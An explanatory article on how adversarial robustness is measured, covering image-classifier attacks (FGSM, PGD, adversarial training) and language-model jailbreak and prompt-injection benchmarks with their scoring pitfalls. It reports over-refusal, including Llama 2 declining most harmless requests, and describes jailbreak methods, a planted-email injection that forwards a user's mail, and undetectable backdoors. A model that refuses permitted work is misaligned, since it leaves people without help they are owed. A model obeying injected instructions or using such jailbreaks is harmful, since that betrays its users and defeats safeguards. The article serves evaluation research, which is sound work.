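# Adversarial robustness metrics and defences fitted to the attacks used to test them

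## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by running a set of attacks against the model and reporting how often its answers stay correct. A high score may mean that inputs that cause failures are rare, or only that the attacks were bad at finding them. The second explanation is more likely when the defence's designers had the same attacks in mind. The field took its present shape in work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the basic definitions are easiest to state for them.

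An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class that scores highest.

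### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known kind is a photograph with a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They altered photographs of different things so that AlexNet, a prominent image network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich", though each looked much like its original.

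Random noise does far less harm than tailored changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought a network's accuracy to zero with tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to addition over many dimensions, and a toy classifier is enough to show it. Suppose a program separates cats from dogs with a linear score, s(x) = w·x + b, and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. It has one weight for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is +1 or −1. The attacker may move each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, a sum of 3,072 small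 terms. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every number whose weight is +1 and raises every number whose weight is −1. All the terms then pull the same way, and the shift is

3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each change and keep the size the same. Most of the terms cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7.

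The worst case is about 55 times larger than the typical random one, because it grows with the number of dimensions while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. (Both sums ignore numbers already at 0 or 1, which can move only one way.)

A cat picture with a score of 10 looks very safe under random testing. The coin flips would have to land nearly six standard deviations from their average to change the label, which happens roughly once in 200 million tries. An attacker can change the label by moving every number one step on the scale from 0 to 255, which shifts the score by 12. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

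Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply. Their main evidence was that an attack derived by assuming linearity also worked on deep networks.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model limits the attacker by specifying its goal, its knowledge, the changes it may make and the resources available to it. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as an integral part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness would be either impossible to refute by experiment or refuted by almost any experiment. For example, an attacker allowed to replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog could change the label every time without showing anything about the classifier's robustness.

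An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat (a targeted attack). In some applications, errors in one direction matter much more than errors in the other. The makers of a malware detector, for example, worry more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

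An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its weights and the workings of the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still hold a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. True robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

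The permitted changes form the perturbation set, discussed in its own section below. The attacker's resources are computation and the number of queries it may make to the model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures both by the number of forward and backward passes through the model, and tests defences at budgets from 4,000 to 12,000 passes. A larger budget can lower the measured robustness but cannot raise it, so a robustness score is incomplete without the budget.

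A threat model limits both what a defender claims and which attacks can disprove that claim. If the claim covers changes up to a stated size, larger changes, or changes measured by a different metric, may show that it has little practical value, but they do not show that it is false.

### Norms, perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Most work on images measures the size of a change with a norm. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the change is δ = x′ − x.

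- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The L1 norm is the total of all the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|.

The perturbation set is then every valid image within a chosen distance ε of the original:

C(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with every number in x′ between 0 and 1}.

The norm determines what kind of change the attacker can make. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number, but only slightly. An L2 limit of 0.5, which is also common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change one number by half its range or every number by about 2/255. An L1 limit suits attacks that concentrate on a few pixels. According to Scionis and colleagues, a model that resists spread-out changes may be much weaker against concentrated ones.

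Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change in the set. For a classifier f and labelled images (x, y),

robust accuracy = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over x′ in C(x) of 1[f(x′) = y] ].

The bracket 1[f(x′) = y] equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if the classifier gets all of the astronomically many members of C(x) right. E is the average over images.

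Accuracy under random noise averages the classifier's correctness over C(x), while robust accuracy takes the minimum. Noise accuracy is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and it can be almost 100 percentage points higher. For the toy classifier at 8/255, the cat picture with a score of 10 adds almost 1 to noise accuracy and exactly 0 to robust accuracy.

Researchers can also measure robustness without fixing ε in advance, by finding the smallest change that fools the model. For the cat picture, this distance is 10/3,072 (about 0.003) in L-infinity, about 0.18 in L2, and 10 in L1. Researchers sometimes report its mean or median over a test set. The distances also determine robust accuracy at any ε, which is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. Scionis and colleagues call the plot of that share against ε the robustness–perturbation curve, and they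 argue that a score at a single ε can mislead. Curves for different models cross, so the ranking of models depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the usual value for L2 changes on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

All of these worst-case quantities share a practical difficulty. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the field's main public leaderboard, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. In practice researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust. A failed one proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. The figure that comes out is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it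 is only as tight as the attacks are good. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, bounds it from below.)

### FGSM and projected gradient descent

The standard attacks use gradients, as training does. Training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L with respect to the weights, which shows which way to adjust each weight. An attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the image, which shows whether slightly increasing each of the image's 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss.

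The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one move of the maximum permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

On a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst-case change in the toy example. On deep networks it is an approximation, but often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change how GoogLeNet, a large image network, labelled a photograph of a panda. The change to the photograph was equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

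A deep network's gradient changes as the image moves, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and checks the direction each time:

1. Start from a random point inside C(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number by a small fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the set: return any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit, and any number outside the range from 0 to 1 to the edge of that range.
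5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then see whether the label is wrong. If it is not, try again from another random start.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), with the gradient taken at xₜ. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the field's default attack. To find out whether it gets stuck, they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Experiments on their own networks supported the conjecture, but it does not account for gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients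 useless without removing the harmful inputs.

How much the measured score depends on the attack is plain from their results for one CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 8/255 throughout.

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
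| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

In the last two rows, the attacker had no access to the network and built the altered images on a substitute, hoping they would also fool the target. Someone who tested only with the weaker substitute would have reported a robust accuracy of 86%, when the true figure is at most 45.8%.

### Adversarial training

The network in the table owed its resistance to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with FGSM. They trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked images, producing fresh attacked images as the network changed, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea as a min-max problem:

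min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the altered image with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the altered images. In each round the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results, and moves to the next batch, where the attack begins afresh against a slightly different model. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, all on the scale from 0 to 255.

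If the inner maximum were exact and the final loss on a dataset close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on that data. PGD only approximates the maximum, and training with a poorer approximation can leave the model vulnerable. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large ε, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but showed no robustness against PGD, which a test with FGSM alone would have missed.

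Adversarial training remains the basis of the leading entries for CIFAR-10, but it takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model on 300 million synthetic images. In 2026 it still heads the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a standard set of four attacks and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 entries for that setting and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unaltered images, these models scored on average 7.6 percentage points below conventionally trained models of the same or a similar design.

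### Why 8/255

The choice of 8/255 does not follow from the mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a sensible classifier should not react to differences too small for the image format to record, which would put the limit near 1/255. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of perturbations that captures perceptual similarity, and they used 8 for CIFAR-10 without arguing for that number. Their public models then became a common target for new attacks. When Croce and colleagues set up their leaderboard in 2020, they adopted thresholds already established in the literature, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They explained that no perturbation within the limit should change an image's true label. Anyone who then wanted to compare a new defence with the old ones had to report a score at 8/255.

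A limit of this kind can be too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which makes robustness meaningless. The problem is milder at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. People would therefore score only about 90% on the test, and a model that matched human judgement would also fall short of 100%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of this size are unrealistically strong and that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Both findings suggest that 8/255 is on the large side for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. However, the human study was small, and results under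 a new limit would not be comparable with years of earlier ones.

### Small changes as a stand-in for real attacks

The more serious objection is to measuring attacks by their size at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. The literature's favourite example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, and Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could simply knock the sign over. They classify attackers by what they need to preserve, which may be the content of a particular image, only an unsuspicious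 appearance or a working payload, or nothing.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most photographs it is a large change in any of these norms. One image can look identical to the original while another at the same L2 distance looks badly damaged. Raising ε to include harmless shifts does not help, because the larger set also includes more of the damaged images.

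Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, accept most of this. They call the norm-based threat model highly limited but defend it because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The second argument is sound for photographs. An attacker who may crop, recolour or redraw a picture may also change its pixels slightly, so the realistic set of changes includes the small one, and robust accuracy over the larger set cannot be higher. A low score at 8/255 therefore means that robust accuracy is also low in the realistic case, though a high score leaves that accuracy unknown. Where the realistic set does not include all the small changes, even a low score may not imply weakness against realistic attacks. For instance, a slight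 change to the numbers that describe a malicious program may correspond to no program that runs.

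## How robustness is scored in language models

A language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware. A robust model keeps refusing when a user tries to bypass that training, and keeps following its user's instructions when an outsider tries to take control of it. Researchers score robustness by counting how often attacks succeed, and the count depends on several choices that do not arise with image classifiers.

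### Why the image definition does not carry over

Robust accuracy requires a set C(x) of permitted changes and a correct label y. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that work on language models has no good equivalent of either. An image attacker has to stay close to the original picture so that the correct label stays the same, which a limit on the norm of the change roughly ensures. A request for bomb-making instructions should fail in any wording, so the attacker may write anything, including role play, gibberish or a conversation over many turns. Attackers who hold the model's weights may even retrain it, which would be a trivial attack on an image classifier because anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers.

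An attack's success is also hard to define. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but deciding whether free text is harmful takes judgement. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some harmful outputs should not count as successes. If an attacker pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the attacker has learned nothing, but no agreed rule excludes such cases.

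Searching for attacks is also harder on language models than on image classifiers. Projected gradient descent relies on changing pixel values by small amounts, but text changes a whole token at a time. Rando and colleagues report that hand-written attacks still beat automatic ones at finding the worst inputs. A failed automatic attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack on an ordinary image classifier.

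Some researchers think jailbreaks are a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, so there is no fixed list of outputs to block. Others reply that the field has merely stopped working on toy problems and could define new ones, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined sub-problems because they let researchers measure progress. Defenders of the norm-based threat model for images made a similar argument.

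### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party has planted in material the model reads while working for its user, who is the victim of the attack rather than the attacker.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the others to an outside address. Forwarding email is a normal task that the assistant should perform when its user asks. The only thing wrong with this instruction is who gave it. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, explain, language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that can call tools such as an email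 client or a banking interface. (Some writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves type text that overrides the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking.)

The complaint about vague definitions of success applies mainly to jailbreaks. An injected instruction usually asks for a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the action happened. Rando and colleagues accept this, but they think prompt injections are hard to evaluate because a realistic environment for the agent is difficult to build and the attacker has unlimited freedom.

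### Attack success rate and its units

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which an attack achieves its goal. A behaviour is one thing that the model should not do, such as writing a phishing email. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the ASR for one behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y).

Here x₁ to x_N are the attack inputs, f_T(xᵢ) is the first T tokens of the model's reply to xᵢ, and c is the judge, a person or model that returns 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

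This formula counts attempts, but many studies instead make several attempts at each behaviour and count the behaviours on which at least one attempt worked. The two methods can give very different figures for the same experiment. If an experiment makes 100 attempts at each of 100 behaviours and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 1%. The ASR per behaviour is 100% if every behaviour had one success, but 1% if all the successes were on a single behaviour. The same problem arises in conversations. If a model refuses four times and complies on the fifth turn, the ASR is 20% per reply and 100% per conversation.

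Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because published figures usually give the share of goals that the attacker reached. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code.

### Query budgets and sampling settings

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

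1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. The same attack on the same model can therefore fail almost always or succeed almost always, depending on how many attempts are allowed.

The attack success rate (ASR) for single attempts does not determine the ASR for many, which also depends on how the chance of success is spread across behaviours. If every behaviour has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts at each give an ASR of about 63%. If attacks always succeed on one behaviour in a hundred and never on the others, the average per attempt is still 1%, but the ASR after 100 attempts is also 1%. An even spread gives the highest ASR for a given average, so 63% is the maximum for an average of 1% over 100 attempts.

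Whether repeated attempts are independent depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeating a request should produce the same reply. At higher temperatures, replies vary, so an attacker can gain by asking again. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings. The ASR for a single reply stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 replies even a small chance per reply makes at least one success much more likely.

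Some published comparisons set an attack success rate (ASR) measured over many attempts against one measured on a single attempt. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it by swapping tokens over many rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request and the 31% from a single reply. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts each and compared them with a baseline of plain requests made once each. When Chouldechova and colleagues put the same plain requests to one of the models 50 times each at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. Under a different judge, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

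Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges of earlier work. A reported query count can also be incomplete. One attack on the JailbreakBench leaderboard, described below, needs only 25 queries on average against a Llama 2 model, but that excludes the queries its designers used to prepare a general template. To compare two ASRs, a reader needs to know the unit, the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the judge for both.

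### How the main benchmarks work

Four benchmarks from 2024 are still common reference points. Each fixes the goals of the attacks but lets researchers bring new attack methods.

| Benchmark | Fixed parts | Open parts | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, reply length, sampling | Attack methods, models and defences | A classifier made from Llama 2 13B; text matching for copyrighted passages |
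| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, reply length, sampling | Attack methods, models and defences | Llama-3-70B with a standard prompt |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden questions, scoring rubric | Attack methods and models | A language model that applies the rubric |
| AgentDojo | User tasks, attacker goals and places for injected text, in each version | Attack texts, agents, defences and new tasks | Program code |

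In HarmBench, an attack method produces inputs for each behaviour, the target model replies at temperature zero with up to 512 tokens, and the judge classifies the replies. Of the 510 behaviours, 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. Some come with a supporting document so that a search engine could not give the attacker the same help. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and forbid tuning attacks or defences on the other 410. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, and every model was weak against at least one attack.

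In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) give the attacker more freedom because they expect a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. Researchers submit their successful inputs, and a public archive stores them with the number of queries used. The archive makes results reproducible, but the stored attacks are static. Chao and colleagues note that replaying attacks found on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR of the defended one. Static attacks also go out of date. A popular hand-written jailbreak worked on 90% of the behaviours for Vicuna, an open model, and on none for two OpenAI models, probably because OpenAI had patched it. Changing the attack on a single model made just as much difference. Llama 2 had an ASR of 0% under two of the four attacks tested, 3% under GCG and 90% under the fourth.

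StrongREJECT does not count successes. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grade each reply by how useful it would be to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusing reply rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. An average of 0.5 on this benchmark could mean that half the replies scored 1 and half scored 0, or that every reply scored 0.5, so it is not comparable with an ASR of 50%. A person with internet access could find the answers to the questions within an hour, which makes replies easy to grade. Older collections were assembled less carefully. In the widely used AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, and Chouldechova and colleagues found tips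 for using adult dating apps among the "harmful" requests in the study by Chu and colleagues.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same setting, which gives

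40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

The attacker's text appears where outsiders could put it, such as in an email or on a web page. Code then compares the state of the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Partial success counts as failure. One goal required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to send out personal data, and the attack success rate for that goal was 0% against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

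AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores should state the version used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the same four settings to test 13 models from six providers. HarmBench has a smaller offshoot, ReliableBench, with 41 behaviours on which judges make fewer mistakes. No common standard has emerged, however. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that anyone had applied consistently across the leading models. They recommend fixing the number of attempts before testing.

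### Judges and judge error

A judge can err by counting a harmless reply as a success (a false positive) or by missing a harmful one (a false negative). If α is the true ASR, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported ASR for single attempts is

(1 − false negative rate) · α + false positive rate · (1 − α).

Chao and colleagues measured both error rates for six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and replies, using the majority vote of three experts as the truth. The last two columns below come from putting those rates into the formula.

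| Judge | False positives | False negatives | Reported ASR if the truth is 5% | Reported ASR if the truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 64.2% | 9.1% | 66% | 78% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 30% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 17% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 14% | 50% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 11% | 24% |

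A true rate of 50% could be reported as anything from 24% to 78%. The distortion is proportionally worst for robust models, because almost all of their replies are harmless and even a modest false positive rate produces more false positives than there are real successes. The figures for a true rate of 5% are probably too high for most tests, though, because a third of the 300 pairs were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, and a plain refusal is much easier to judge. Chao and colleagues recorded several ASRs of 0%, which they could not have done if their judge had wrongly flagged 11.6% of all harmless replies.

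A judge's error rate depends on the replies it is tested on. Souly and colleagues had people grade 1,361 replies and found almost no average bias in the HarmBench classifier, while text matching overestimated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same classifier right only 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain harmful requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. For that study, people labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under several attacks, all of which a judge based on StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Because the sample includes only flagged replies, it leaves out the easy refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the replies that make up a reported ASR rather than to judges in general.

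Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 attempts, if its errors are independent. Best-of-N, an attack that submits up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, is especially prone to false successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest attack success rate of all the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

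A judge's errors can also differ between the models being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model.

Some disagreement between judges comes from different definitions of success. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if it clearly tries to carry out the behaviour, even if, for example, the malware it contains would not run. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, which is useful for testing whether refusal training has held. StrongREJECT measures how much the attacker has gained, which may be little even when the model complies. Yong and colleagues had reported an ASR of 43% against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and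 colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They then tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without refusal training, so that only the quality of the answers could vary. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

A defence can also be fitted to the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the defence runs the benchmark's judge on every reply and blocks whatever the judge flags. Its ASR would always be zero, even if harmful replies that the judge misses got through. Chao and colleagues therefore forbid attacks and defences on JailbreakBench from using its official judge.

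### False refusals and lost usefulness

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests, so such a model would get the best possible score on both. A defence that makes a model refuse more often can therefore appear to improve robustness, and researchers need a second measurement to detect whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

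JailbreakBench measures how often models refuse harmless requests, using 100 that each share a topic with one of its harmful requests. For example, a harmful request for a fake charity's business plan is paired with a harmless one about businesses that have misused charitable donations. Without any added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%. Much of Llama 2's apparent resistance to jailbreaks may therefore be a general readiness to refuse. Chao and colleagues flag models and defences that refuse more than 90% of the harmless set, which is a very lenient limit. They describe the test as a quick check and recommend broader tests of usefulness alongside it.

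AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate (ASR). An agent that did nothing would score zero on all three. Together, the figures also show that an agent may resist an attack only because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Such a model's ASR could rise as the model improved, even if it became no more likely to obey injected instructions.

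## Theory: what a fixed set of attacks can and cannot establish

Researchers score both image classifiers and language models with a limited number of attacks, but a claim of robustness usually covers every attack the threat model allows. A short proof shows the direction of the resulting error but not its size, and most of the difficulty in interpreting robustness scores comes from not knowing the size.

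### The upper-bound argument

Take a classifier f, a labelled image (x, y) and a finite number of attacks, each of which returns some member of the perturbation set C(x). Let A(x) be the collection of images that the attacks return. A(x) is part of C(x), and the minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole:

min over x′ in A(x) of 1[f(x′) = y] ≥ min over x′ in C(x) of 1[f(x′) = y].

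Averaging both sides over the images preserves the inequality. The left side becomes the accuracy against the attacks and the right side becomes the robust accuracy, so the accuracy against the attacks is an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

The proof holds however weak the attacks are. Even an attack that always returned the original image would give a valid upper bound, equal to the ordinary accuracy. Adding an attack can only lower the upper bound or leave it unchanged, and no finite number of failed attacks gives a lower bound above zero.

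Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly before any attack. Attack A finds misclassified versions of images 1 to 40, and attack B finds misclassified versions of images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% correct. Together they succeed on 70 images and leave 30% correct. The true robust accuracy may be anything from 0% to 30%, because a third attack might succeed on some or all of the remaining images.

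The example also shows why separate scores for each attack are not enough. Two attacks that each succeed on 40 images could together leave robust accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image, then averaging. They also warn against padding a test with near-duplicate attacks. For example, one older attack differs from projected gradient descent (PGD) only in its starting point, so running both adds little.

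For language models the bound is reversed, because the attack success rate (ASR) counts failures of the defence. If the judge makes no false positives, the share of behaviours on which at least one tested attack is judged successful is a lower bound on the share on which some permitted attack would succeed.

Longer testing does not always narrow the gap between measured and actual robustness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can build a classifier with a hidden backdoor that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a normally trained one. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can turn ordinary inputs into adversarial examples that others have no practical way of finding.

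### Weak attacks as a surrogate objective

Designers also use attack scores to decide what to build, which can widen the gap. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe this with two quantities. The true adversarial risk, L(θ), is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise: the model's average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The surrogate risk uses the image that a particular attack a returns:

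L̂(θ, a) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ loss(θ, a(θ, x, y), y) ].

The difference, L(θ) − L̂(θ, a), is the model's obscurity to the attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the reported accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. The upper-bound argument shows that obscurity is never negative. Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias. It may be too high or too low by chance, and testing on more images reduces that error but does not reduce obscurity.

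A designer can lower the surrogate risk by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the attack to find, and one cannot tell from the score which has happened. Hiding them can be very easy. If a model outputs only its winning label instead of a probability for each class, an attack has no useful gradient to follow, but the model labels every image as it did before, so the adversarial examples remain.

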